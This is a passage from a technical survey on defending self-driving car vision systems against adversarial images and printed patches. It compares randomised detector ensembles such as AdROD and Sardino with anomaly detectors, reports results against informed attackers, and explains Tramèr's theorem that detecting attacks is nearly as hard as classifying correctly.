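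The design relies on attacks rarely transferring from one network to another. Of the attacks that fooled the factory network, 7% also fooled a newly trained network on GTSRB signs and 17% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Across three datasets, 20 new networks all agreed on 49% of the attacked images, and in 99.5% of those cases the attack had fooled none of them. But each attack made only the smallest change needed to fool the factory network, and someone who pastes a poster on a sign has little reason to keep the change that small. More attacks transferred when the changes were larger.

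To save time, Song and colleagues' system first runs three randomly chosen networks and adds more only while they disagree. This approach took between a fifth and a half of the time needed to run all 20. AdROD later used a similar scheme.

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) avoids the retraining by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes in 256 random numbers and produces a small sign classifier in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the car can use a new ensemble for every frame. Training rewards accurate classifiers and varied weights, and exposes the classifiers to a second network that learns to produce adversarial images. On GTSRB, the accuracy of 100,000 generated classifiers ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

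In the 2022 experiments, the defence worked much better when attackers did not know which ensemble was in use. An attacker who had the exact ensemble got past both the vote and the alarm 52% of the time when the false alarm rate was 1.1%, and 37% of the time when it was 5.2%. Attackers who had only the training data built their images on a substitute network, and the defence stopped between 88% and 97.5% of these images, depending on the type of attack, at a false alarm rate of about 2%. Song and colleagues counted every flagged image as stopped, assuming that a person would then classify it correctly.

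The 88% figure is for adversarial patches, and it makes the defence look more effective than it was, because the patches had fooled the substitute network itself on only 33% of signs. The defence reduced their success from roughly 33% to 12%. The team also drove the system around Singapore, but they did so to measure processing time and included no attacks.

Generating a new ensemble for every frame makes it harder to test. Testing 100 new classifiers on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds, so a car that replaces them every frame drives with networks that nobody has tested individually. The car can store the random numbers used to generate them, at 5.5 megabytes an hour, which would let investigators rebuild the ensemble after an accident.

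### Small random changes to a tested detector

The hypernetwork in Sardino generates all the weights of a classifier with only two convolutional layers. Object detectors are much larger. A hypernetwork that generates all the weights of the small YOLO model needs 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector, and it trains poorly. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, had a similar problem with detectors for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, so they generated only some of the layers and left the others fixed.

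AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps all the weights of a tested factory detector and generates a small correction to them:

Θ′ = Θ + BA.

Here Θ is the table of weights in one layer, with b rows and a columns. B has b rows and r columns, and A has r rows and a columns, so their product BA has the same size as Θ. The rank r is set to 4, so for a layer of 512 by 512 weights the hypernetwork outputs 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This shrinks the whole hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters, 1.6% of the number in the standard version. A rank of 1 badly reduced the detector's accuracy, and a rank of 64 made training unstable. Accuracy was best at a rank of 32, but higher ranks made the defence less robust.

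The hypernetwork trains only on ordinary, unattacked images. Training minimises

L = average detection error + (β/N) · Σ γₙ²,

where N is the number of generated layers and γₙ measures how strongly the weights in layer n correlate between one generated detector and another. A larger β therefore pushes the detectors' weights further apart. Above 2.5 it brought no further gain in robustness, while accuracy fell sharply. But two networks can differ in every weight and still react to a patch in the same way.

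Wu and colleagues therefore also vary the input to each detector. The random vector that produces a detector's weights also sets a rule for shuffling its input. AdROD divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, averages the random vector down to 16 numbers and ranks them. It rearranges the red values in every block according to this ranking, and uses shifted versions of the ranking for green and blue. Each detector learns to process images shuffled by its own rule. No value moves more than three pixels horizontally or vertically, so a sign that is large in the frame keeps its outline, but the fine texture of a patch is different in each detector's input.

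Wu and colleagues measured the effect of each component with a patch attack on stop signs from COCO. In the versions with ten generated detectors, the system kept every object that any of them reported:

| Version | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Undefended detector with shuffled input | 83.4% | 0.132 |
| Ten generated detectors, no added diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
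| Ten with different weights | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Ten with different shuffling | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Ten with both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Ten detectors without added diversity are hardly better than one. Compared with that baseline, giving each detector different weights reduces the attack's success by 9 percentage points, shuffling the image differently for each reduces it by 21, and doing both reduces it by 51. Shuffling images for a detector that was not trained on shuffled images makes the attack more successful and ruins ordinary detection.

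### Telling hidden objects from false detections

Keeping every detector's reports also keeps their mistakes, which is the main reason mAP falls to 0.424 in the last row. Raising the confidence threshold would remove many false detections, but it would also remove the attacked sign, which often has a low score. In its continuous mode, AdROD separates false detections from attacked signs by measuring how much the ten detectors disagree.

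Every detector assigns an objectness score to each of a fixed set of candidate positions in the image, so AdROD can compare the ten scores position by position. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign from five detectors, which score it 0.05, while the other five score it 0.7. The variance is 0.106. A bush that all ten detectors faintly mistake for a sign might get a score between 0.3 and 0.4 from each, with a variance of about 0.001. Wu and colleagues found that among detections with a confidence below 0.5, attacked objects were concentrated at the positions where the detectors disagreed most.

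AdROD therefore accepts any detection with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below that, it considers only the ten positions with the highest variance and drops any detection under the usual threshold of 0.3. Because the rule sets no minimum variance, some weak detections can qualify even in a frame with no attack.

AdROD then merges the ensemble's detections with those of the factory detector, which has processed the same frame without shuffling. If only one of the two detects an object, AdROD keeps that detection. If their boxes overlap substantially and the labels match, it keeps the factory detector's box, which is usually more accurate. If the labels differ, it keeps only the ensemble's detection when that has the higher confidence, and otherwise keeps both. Merging raises mAP again, to 0.541, close to the undefended detector's 0.562, without making the attack more successful.

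The merging rules also explain why AdROD cannot stop appearing attacks. If a projected sign fools the factory detector, the false detection goes into the final list even if none of the ten generated detectors finds the sign. Wu and colleagues limit their claims to attacks on real objects and suggest that false objects need a separate check.

The LiDAR defence, by contrast, discards a detected car unless at least half of its generated detectors find one in about the same place, so it can also reject cars that do not exist. An attack that injected laser points to create a false car succeeded in 65.6% of frames without the defence. With the defence, it succeeded in 4.2% if the attacker knew only the original detector.

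### Running the ensemble only when an object vanishes

The continuous mode takes 13.11 times as long per frame as the undefended detector. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, it processes 5.4 frames a second, or about 185 milliseconds a frame. This exceeds the 100 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues cite as a representative limit for perception in a self-driving car.

The on-demand mode normally runs only the factory detector and a tracker. The tracker is a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position, size and motion from noisy measurements and predicts where the object will be in the next frame. An object that drives away or passes behind another usually shrinks or becomes partly covered before it disappears. But a patch tends to take effect suddenly, when the car comes within a certain distance, so the detector loses a sign that was still growing in the image.

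AdROD puts such an object on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the factory detector finds it again within three frames, the system treats the gap as an ordinary miss. Otherwise it generates detectors one at a time and accepts only detections that match the predicted position. It stops once it has recovered every object on the list. In one outdoor recording, the patch took effect in frame 126 and the ensemble started in frame 128, after the third miss.

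In an outdoor test, waiting only one frame lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 3.3%, but almost every momentary miss then started the ensemble. Waiting five frames raised the rate to 7.9%. At 20 frames a second, a three-frame wait takes 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

With no attack, the on-demand mode takes 1.03 times as long as the undefended detector to process a frame. Under attack, it took 5.08 times as long on average, running at 13.9 frames a second. This multiple equals 1.21k + 1.03, where k is the number of generated detectors, so the system needed about three on average to recover the object. If a patch defeats all ten, the multiple rises to 13.13, about the same as in the continuous mode. If the system keeps failing to recover the object, it issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

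This mode can act only if the factory detector has found and tracked the object at least once. If a patch hides the sign from the detector the whole time it is in view, no track exists and nothing starts the ensemble. Wu and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, and their own patch failed beyond 12 metres. A sign that first appears at close range, for example from behind a parked lorry, would give the system less time to establish a track. Wu and colleagues propose running the ensemble periodically as a fallback.

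### Printed patches on the road and digital ones on other objects

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection* that an early version of the defence detected a stop sign with a printed patch in 92% of frames indoors and 98% outdoors.

The 2026 study tested AdROD on the drive along a private road. A printed patch had hidden the stop sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD, the average attack success rate was 2.5% in the continuous mode and 5.8% in the on-demand mode. These averages cover the whole approach, including the stretch from 20 to 12 metres where even the undefended detector detected the sign. Adversarial training on patched stop signs did about as well as AdROD, but a detector trained on patched images of people did much worse.

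The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge, where another party recorded the images. The car drove at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera that took ten frames a second, and the sign appeared smaller than in the team's own test. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames against the undefended detector, 31.0% against the continuous mode and 34.5% against the on-demand mode. A second patch, optimised at a lower resolution, succeeded in 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4% of frames respectively.

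Both modes more than halved the attack's success but failed in between a fifth and a third of the frames. The clips were probably very short, since the first set of percentages matches 22, 9 and 10 frames out of 29, which would be about three seconds of driving. A car that loses a third of the frames may still stop at a stop sign, because the tracker can bridge short gaps, but the 2.5% from the private road should not be taken as typical of other cameras.

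Wu and colleagues also added patches digitally to images of stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars, and compared the continuous mode with six other defences. The table gives the attack success rate of the patch that worked best on the undefended detector for each type of object. Gradient smoothing blurs areas with strong local contrast, and patch removal uses a network trained to find patches and cover them:

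| Object | Undefended | Gradient smoothing | Patch removal | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.1% | 64.4% | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Person | 68.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light | 72.9% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car | 91.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

AdROD had the lowest or second-lowest rate for all ten combinations of object and patch in the full test. The defences that beat it did so in the conditions that suited them best. Adversarial training was slightly better on stop signs, which were in its training data, but gave almost no protection when the object was a person. Patch removal did best on traffic lights, whose patches had the square, noisy look that the method is designed to detect, but had no effect on the stop-sign patches. AdROD's advantage is that it depends little on what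 a patch looks like or where it appears.

This also held for semi-transparent patterns covering the whole stop sign, where AdROD did better than every rival up to an opacity of 0.3. Above that, the pattern distorted the sign so much that all the detectors performed poorly. The method also worked with Faster R-CNN, which has a different structure. With only two generated detectors, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 9.0% and mAP fell from 0.252 to 0.223.

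In all these tests, the attacker had optimised the patch against the undefended detector, so the tests measure how well the patch transfers to the defended system. The developers also tested their own defences. Two of them, Qun Song and Rui Tan, worked on every moving-target system described here, including the one for LiDAR. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences from other groups under uniform conditions, but did not include Sardino or AdROD.

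### Attackers who know the generator

Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker more and more of AdROD's components. At each optimisation step, the attacker assembles two or ten substitute detectors, shuffles the patched image for each one, and changes the patch to lower the average confidence score for the sign across the substitutes and the factory detector.

| What the attacker has | Substitutes | Success against the undefended detector | Success against AdROD |
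|---|---|---|---|
| Factory detector only | none | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also detectors generated in the past | 2 | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| Also detectors generated in the past | 10 | 32.6% | 18.4% |
| Also the hypernetwork | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Also the hypernetwork | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| All of these | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| All of these | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

The most successful attack reached 25.7%, only about six percentage points more than the attack that ignored the defence. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results with ten substitutes to the difficulty of finding one patch that hides the sign from so many detectors. They take this as evidence that AdROD remains robust when the attacker knows its components.

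The table also suggests that the attacks may not have been as strong as possible. An attacker with the hypernetwork can draw new substitutes at every step. Whether the attacker uses two or ten at a time, the search then estimates nearly the same quantity, the patch's average effect over all the detectors that AdROD might generate. Ten give a more accurate estimate, so they should produce a patch at least as good if the search runs long enough. However, the patch made with ten could barely fool the undefended detector. With two substitutes, the attacker with every component also did slightly worse than the one without the stock of past detectors, although it could have ignored that stock.

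Other studies support this. Zhu and colleagues obtained stronger patches from three detectors than from two, and chose two for their own attack only because the third made the optimisation require much more computation. In the LiDAR study, knowing the hypernetwork raised the attacker's success rate from 5.2% to 14.3% for hiding a car with pieces of cardboard, and from 4.2% to 24.2% for creating a false car with a laser. Xu and colleagues still found their defence far better than none, as the same attacks succeeded about 65% of the time without it.

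Wu and colleagues also tried attacking the disagreement rule itself. They added the variance of the objectness scores to the quantity that the attacker minimises, so that the substitute detectors would agree and the hidden sign would not stand out. Every version of this attack did worse than the 25.7% reached without the extra term. They argue that hiding the sign conflicts with making the detectors agree. This holds only while the patch fools some of the detectors, since a patch that hid the sign from all ten would achieve both. But the search can also reduce the variance by making the patch harmless, so that every detector finds the sign. The patch became less effective against the undefended detector when the extra term had a large weight, which suggests that this sometimes happened.

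Testers have overestimated randomised defences before. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) summarises earlier findings that these defences hold up against attackers with partial knowledge but fail against those with full knowledge. Attackers usually defeat them by averaging over the random choices, an approach also tried against AdROD.

Zheng and colleagues compared patch defences and found that informed attackers could get past many of them, but that those built on complex or random models resisted relatively well. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising a patch through such models. That difficulty is real protection if no better search exists, but gradient masking produces the same test result. The 25.7% is therefore best read as the success rate of the strongest attack tried so far, and a longer search by an independent team could well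 find a stronger one.

These figures also assume that the random numbers remain secret. An attacker who could predict them would know the coming ensembles, and the 52% success rate against Sardino shows how much such knowledge can help. A stolen record of past numbers is less useful because a sticker has to work against detectors that do not exist yet. An intruder with access to the car's computer could read each new ensemble as it appears, but the Sardino paper excludes this case because such an intruder could sabotage the car directly.

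### Stopping at a simulated junction

Wu and colleagues tested whether recovered detections lead to safe stops by simulating a car approaching a patched stop sign at constant speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. They used OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator, and ran detection and control 20 times a second. They counted a stop as missed if the car never confirmed the sign and did not brake for it, and as marginal if the car halted on the line or slightly beyond it. When the sign had no patch, the car stopped safely at every speed, with or without AdROD.

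With the patch, the undefended car got rapidly worse at stopping as its speed increased. Both AdROD modes stopped the car every time up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode still missed no stops, but the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because the sign appeared in too few frames for the tracker to follow it and notice its loss. When the team weakened the patch by matching its brightness to the surroundings, the undefended car at 40 km/h still missed more than half of its stops with a 60% match and more than a tenth with a full match. Neither AdROD mode missed any stops in these runs.

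At 20 to 35 km/h, the car stopped slightly farther from the line in on-demand mode than in continuous mode. Once active, the on-demand mode follows the sign steadily, while the continuous mode can react late if the patch does not immediately make the detectors disagree. At 40 km/h, the three-frame wait uses up more of the braking distance, so the car stops earlier in continuous mode.

The Jetson falls far short of twenty detections a second in the continuous mode, so the team repeated the runs with slower detection. At 20 to 30 km/h, both modes still had almost no missed or marginal stops. At 40 km/h and five to ten detections a second, the on-demand mode missed more stops, while the continuous mode again missed none. The Jetson's slower speed therefore does not rule out the continuous mode at city speeds, although at 40 km/h the car travels about two metres while the Jetson processes one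 frame. The simulation covers only one manoeuvre and an ordinary patch, not the patches that Wu and colleagues had optimised against AdROD.

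## Detectors that judge a single image by its statistics

AdROD generates up to ten extra detectors because a patch may fool any one network. A simpler defence keeps a single network and adds an anomaly detector, which scores each image separately and flags those above a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using only clean images, for instance so that 5% of them exceed it. This requires no examples of attacks and fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, though that rate would mean many alarms on an ordinary drive.

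Two figures describe how well such a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that score above the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

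Researchers developed most of these scores for classifiers. In a car, such an anomaly detector would score the cropped sign, so it could not notice a hiding attack, which stops the vision system from finding the sign to crop.

### Comparing the image with simplified copies

An attack with a small budget ε changes fine detail that people do not need in order to recognise the object. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector that removes such detail and checks whether the network's answer changes. It simplifies the image in three ways. It reduces the colour depth to five bits, which rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels instead of 256. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, often 2 by 2 pixels, which removes isolated bright or dark dots but keeps edges. A second filter averages similar small regions, even if they are far apart in the image.

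The score is the L1 distance between the two lists of class probabilities:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_s)‖₁ = Σ |g_c(x) − g_c(x_s)|,

where g_c(x) is the probability of class c for the original image, x_s is the simplified copy, and the sum runs over all classes. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the network is certain of a different label each time. Suppose the network gives a clean sign 95% for "stop" and 5% for "80 km/h", and gives its simplified copy 90% and 10%. The score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Now an attack raises "80 km/h" to 98%, but simplifying the image brings "stop" back up to 85%. The score is 0.83 + 0.83 = 1.66.

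When the detector applies several filters, it uses the highest of their scores, because each filter suits different attacks. Every clean image therefore also gets the score of the filter that damages it most.

The developers chose a threshold that at most 5% of clean images exceeded, then tested the detector on other images. The best combinations of filters detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 86% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The false alarm rate on ImageNet was 8.3%. For a comparison with another detector, the developers lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.3%, and their detector then detected 62% of successful attacks.

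The thresholds show how much simplifying a clean image changes the classifier's answer. For digits, the threshold was 0.003, so simplification hardly affected the answers. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.14. Half the score is the share of probability that moves between labels, so simplification moved more than 57% of the probability for about one clean photograph in twenty. An attacked image triggers the alarm only if simplification moves more than that.

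The detector did worst against two older attacks that make relatively large changes. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of successful one-step attacks and 55% of those from a simple multi-step method. The developers suspect that their filters remove small changes well and large ones poorly. If so, stickers and posters would be hard to detect, because a patch that survives blur, distance and changes of light would probably survive the filters too. The network would then give the same wrong answer for the original and the simplified copy, so the score would be close to 0.

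### Distance from the training data

A classifier's confidence depends on which side of the boundary between two classes an image falls on and how far it is from that boundary. An image unlike anything in the training data can therefore still receive a confidence near 100%. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead measures how far the image is from the training data.

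They take the features f(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before it assigns a label. From the training images they calculate the average features μ_c of every class c. They also calculate one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature normally varies around its class average and which features vary together. The score is

M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

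Without its minus sign, the expression in brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to class c. M(x) is therefore the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class, and the system raises an alarm when M(x) falls below a threshold.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. Euclidean distance would treat the two deviations alike, and in the researchers' tests it was worse at separating unusual images from normal ones.

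Lee and colleagues also calculate the score at several layers of the network and add the results, using weights fitted on a separate set of images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their detector caught 95.8% of the images from a strong attack on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. When they showed a CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers, a kind of picture it had never seen, the detector flagged 96.4%, while a threshold on the network's confidence flagged 32.5%.

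The detector's weakness is that it takes its features from the network under attack. An attacker who can move the features into another class may also be able to move them close to that class's average, where M(x) is high. The tests did not measure this risk because they used attacks designed to fool only the classifier.

A detector of this type also works only with the network it was built for. If a manufacturer replaces the sign classifier in a software update, the new network's features have different meanings and perhaps a different number of dimensions, so the old averages and covariances no longer apply. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, adapted a trained detector to a new network by learning small corrections to the new features. Averaged over three datasets and three changes of network, the adapted detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch, although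 training from scratch remained competitive when there was very little data. The manufacturer would still have to adapt or retrain the detector and test it again after each change to the network.

### Rebuilding the image and measuring the error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it on clean images only, so it learns to rebuild those well. The score is the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖, where x is the original image and ae(x) is the rebuilt one. A large error suggests that x is not a normal image. Meng and Chen introduced this as a defence in *MagNet* (2017). They used it to avoid training on attacked images, since detectors trained that way had either raised many false alarms or missed attacks weaker than those in their training set. Their detector is less effective when the attack changes the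 image only slightly or the autoencoder rebuilds the change along with the rest of the image, because the reconstruction error is then small.

In 2025, researchers tested autoencoders on GTSRB, using sign images scaled to 50 by 50 pixels. Their classifier correctly identified 98.8% of clean test signs. They attacked it with a one-step method and a multi-step method, at budgets from ε = 0.001 to ε = 0.1. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to 25.5%, and the multi-step attack reduced it further.

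They first trained an autoencoder to turn attacked images of signs back into clean ones before classification. At best, this restored about 10 percentage points of accuracy under the one-step attack and about 30 under the multi-step attack, which they judged inadequate for a self-driving car.

The autoencoder detected attacks best at the largest budget, ε = 0.1, where it caught 93.9% of attacked signs and 94.9% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked signs, its false alarm rate was about 5%. It worked poorly at small budgets because a slightly altered sign is nearly identical to a clean one, so the autoencoder rebuilds both about equally well.

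The researchers then trained another autoencoder to rebuild the feature maps from the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the picture, because a small change to the pixels can make a large difference there. This version detected 72% of attacked signs at the low end of the budget range and all of them at ε = 0.1. It also flagged about 70% of clean signs, so at the smallest budgets it was barely better than flagging 70% of all signs at random. The researchers consider this false alarm rate acceptable because a false alarm leads only to a cautious fallback, while a missed attack could make the car ignore a sign. The attacks targeted the classifier and did not try to keep the reconstruction error low.

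Patches need a different score, because averaging the error over a whole scene would hide a small region of high error. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) averages the error over small overlapping squares and keeps the highest value. It fits a normal distribution to the errors of squares in clean images and flags an image if its highest value is far into the upper tail.

The patch was a colourful square of 25 by 25 pixels, pasted at 80% opacity into scenes of 320 by 320 pixels. The detector's AUROC was 0.965 on COCO and 0.941 on a small collection of military and civilian vehicles. It worked best when the squares it averaged over were the same size as the patch. With 25-pixel squares, it was close to chance on patches of 10 or 15 pixels. Of the patch designs, a checkerboard was the easiest to detect and a picture of a banana was the hardest.

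Liezenga and colleagues wanted to find poisoned training images, in which an attacker has planted a pattern to teach the network a false association. Their patches were therefore not optimised to fool a trained network. A roadside attacker could choose a patch with soft contrasts, more like the banana than the checkerboard, though this might weaken the attack.

### Uncertain predictions

Another group of detectors assumes that networks are less certain about attacked images. The simplest uses the highest class probability and raises an alarm when it is low. A variant called the energy score uses the raw outputs z_c from which the network calculates its probabilities:

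E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_c).

A high energy means that the raw outputs for all classes are low. Two images can have the same probabilities but different energies, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw outputs.

A more elaborate method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. If the system keeps dropout on after training, it can run the same image T times and get a slightly different answer each time. The uncertainty is the variance of these answers,

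U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t(x) − p̄(x)‖²,

where p_t(x) is the list of class probabilities in run t and p̄(x) is the average list. According to *Feature Squeezing*, which summarises this earlier work, the developers of the dropout detector found that the runs seldom disagreed on clean images and often disagreed on attacked ones. The method is close to an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, and it needs T runs per image.

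Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes leave the image near a border between classes, where the network's confidence is low. An attacker who continues past that point can get a wrong label with high confidence, and a confidence threshold then offers no protection. In ordinary driving, a distant, dirty or half-covered sign can lower the network's confidence as much as an attack does.

### Detectors from factory inspection

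Manufacturers use anomaly detectors to find scratches and missing parts on products. These detectors learn only from pictures of faultless products, so they need no examples of defects. This also makes them attractive for driving, because nobody can list in advance every object that might lie in the road or every pattern an attacker might print.

PatchCore is one of the best-known detectors of this kind. It divides normal images into small regions, computes features for each with a network trained on ordinary photographs, and stores a representative selection of those features in a memory bank. For a new image, it measures the distance from each region's features to the nearest stored example. The largest distance determines the image's anomaly score.

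Liezenga and colleagues tried PatchCore on their patched COCO scenes and got an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Two other inspection methods, CFA and EfficientAD, also scored about 0.5, and a fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.637. PatchCore had worked as expected when the team repeated the method's original tests on factory images.

The memory bank may have been unable to represent the variety of everyday scenes. Photographs of one product on an assembly line are nearly identical, so a modest number of stored examples covers everything normal and a defect stands out. COCO contains photographs of kitchens, beaches, football matches and street corners, so many regions of a clean photograph lie far from every stored example. A patch covering 0.6% of the picture then adds little to the score.

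The test may have been harder for PatchCore than necessary. On COCO, the method needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory, so the team built the memory bank from a random 5% of the training images and then kept only 1% of the features. A larger bank might have done better. A camera on a fixed bus route would also record less variety than COCO contains.

The benchmark *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for the same kind of detector. It compares eight inspection methods on 1,850 frames from ten simulated road scenes. About 15% of the frames contain an out-of-place object on the road. With its standard feature network, PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting frames with such an object.

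PatchCore was much worse at showing where the object was. Its average precision for marking the right pixels was 0.09, compared with 0.66 for Dinomaly, which learns to rebuild the features of normal images. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to PatchCore's memory bank, which does not record where in the picture each region came from. Because it could flag the right frame while marking the wrong place, PatchCore may also have been reacting to something else that distinguished these frames. That is hard to rule out with only ten scenes from one simulator.

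A small version of Dinomaly took only 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel i5 processor and needed only 38 megabytes of memory. Dinomaly tended to miss objects that covered very few pixels, such as distant ones, and a patched stop sign 30 metres away would be similarly small. It also sometimes marked the wrong area on curves.

AD4AD contains no attacks, and a detector that does well on unusual obstacles, such as an animal on the motorway, may not do as well on deliberate attempts to deceive the camera. A projected stop sign is an attack, but the car reacts to it because it resembles thousands of stop signs in the training data. Printed patches fall in between, since they look odd beside a plain road surface but less so in a street full of advertisements, graffiti and shop windows. Detectors that search specifically for patches use narrower clues than general unusualness.

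### When the attacker knows the score

Most of the detection rates above were measured against attacks that ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten early detectors and got past all of them once the attack took the detector into account. Many of the detectors also missed attacks made without knowledge of them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed signs of an adversarial example came from particular attacks and were not properties of adversarial examples in general.

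He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that combinations of weak defences were little stronger against an informed attacker than their best member, even though an attack had to defeat every member at once. They tested feature squeezing, an ensemble of specialised networks, and a set of three detectors that different groups had designed independently. Images made to pass one defence often passed others, which may explain the result, since it means the detectors shared weaknesses, as the networks in an ensemble can.

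A test from November 2026 gives current figures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked five detectors on three sets of small images, with ε = 8/255 and thresholds set for about 5% false alarms. They optimised each attack against the detector's own score as well as the classifier. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted as normal:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (STL-10) |
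|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy score | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Detector trained on the network's activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Separate verifier network | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector in this test ignored correlations between features, so Lee and colleagues' full version might do somewhat better, but this one failed by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.0055, so it rated the attacked image as more normal than the clean one in more than 99% of comparisons. A detector that could not tell the two apart would have scored 0.5. This one did far worse because the attacker had used its score to make the attacked images look typical.

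The verifier is the researchers' own design. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and they train it to recover the true label from attacked images, including images made to mislead the verifier itself. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer:

A(x) = 1 − π(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the classifier's label and π the verifier's probability. This is a two-member ensemble in which one member has had adversarial training and disagreement triggers rejection. The adversarial training provides nearly all the protection. In an experiment without it, the share of attacks that got through rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The verifier pays for it in accuracy, with 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images labelled correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier.

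Even so, more than half of the attacks got through on all three datasets. The verifier was trained only on attacks that limited the change to each pixel. When attacks limited the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, 95.6% passed on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on the house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10. The test did not include patches, which differ from the training attacks far more than these do.

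### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting a suspicious image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly. Many researchers had turned to detectors after failing to make classifiers robust, because rejection looked easier.

The theorem uses two definitions, both based on a distance d(x, x′) between images. A detector is robust for a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, gives either the correct label or a rejection. It must label x itself correctly because otherwise a detector could meet the definition by rejecting everything. A classifier, which cannot reject images, is robust for x at distance ε/2 if it gives the correct label to every image within ε/2 of x.

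Tramèr showed that anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
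3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

When an attacker changes x to x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2, x̂ lies within ε of x, where the detector catches every misclassification. So if the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ is correct.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something. The clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different image x′ first, but the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

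d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ also lies within ε of x, where every image the detector accepts has the correct label. The classifier is therefore right in both cases and never uses the random label. If the detector is robust for 80% of clean images, the classifier is robust for at least 80%.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to another image within ε/2 of it.

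Nobody could run the constructed classifier in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if the search may move each by up to 4 of the 255 steps, each value has nine possible settings. That gives 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The theorem therefore does not supply a usable defence, and it does not rule out that detectors are much easier to run than equally good classifiers.

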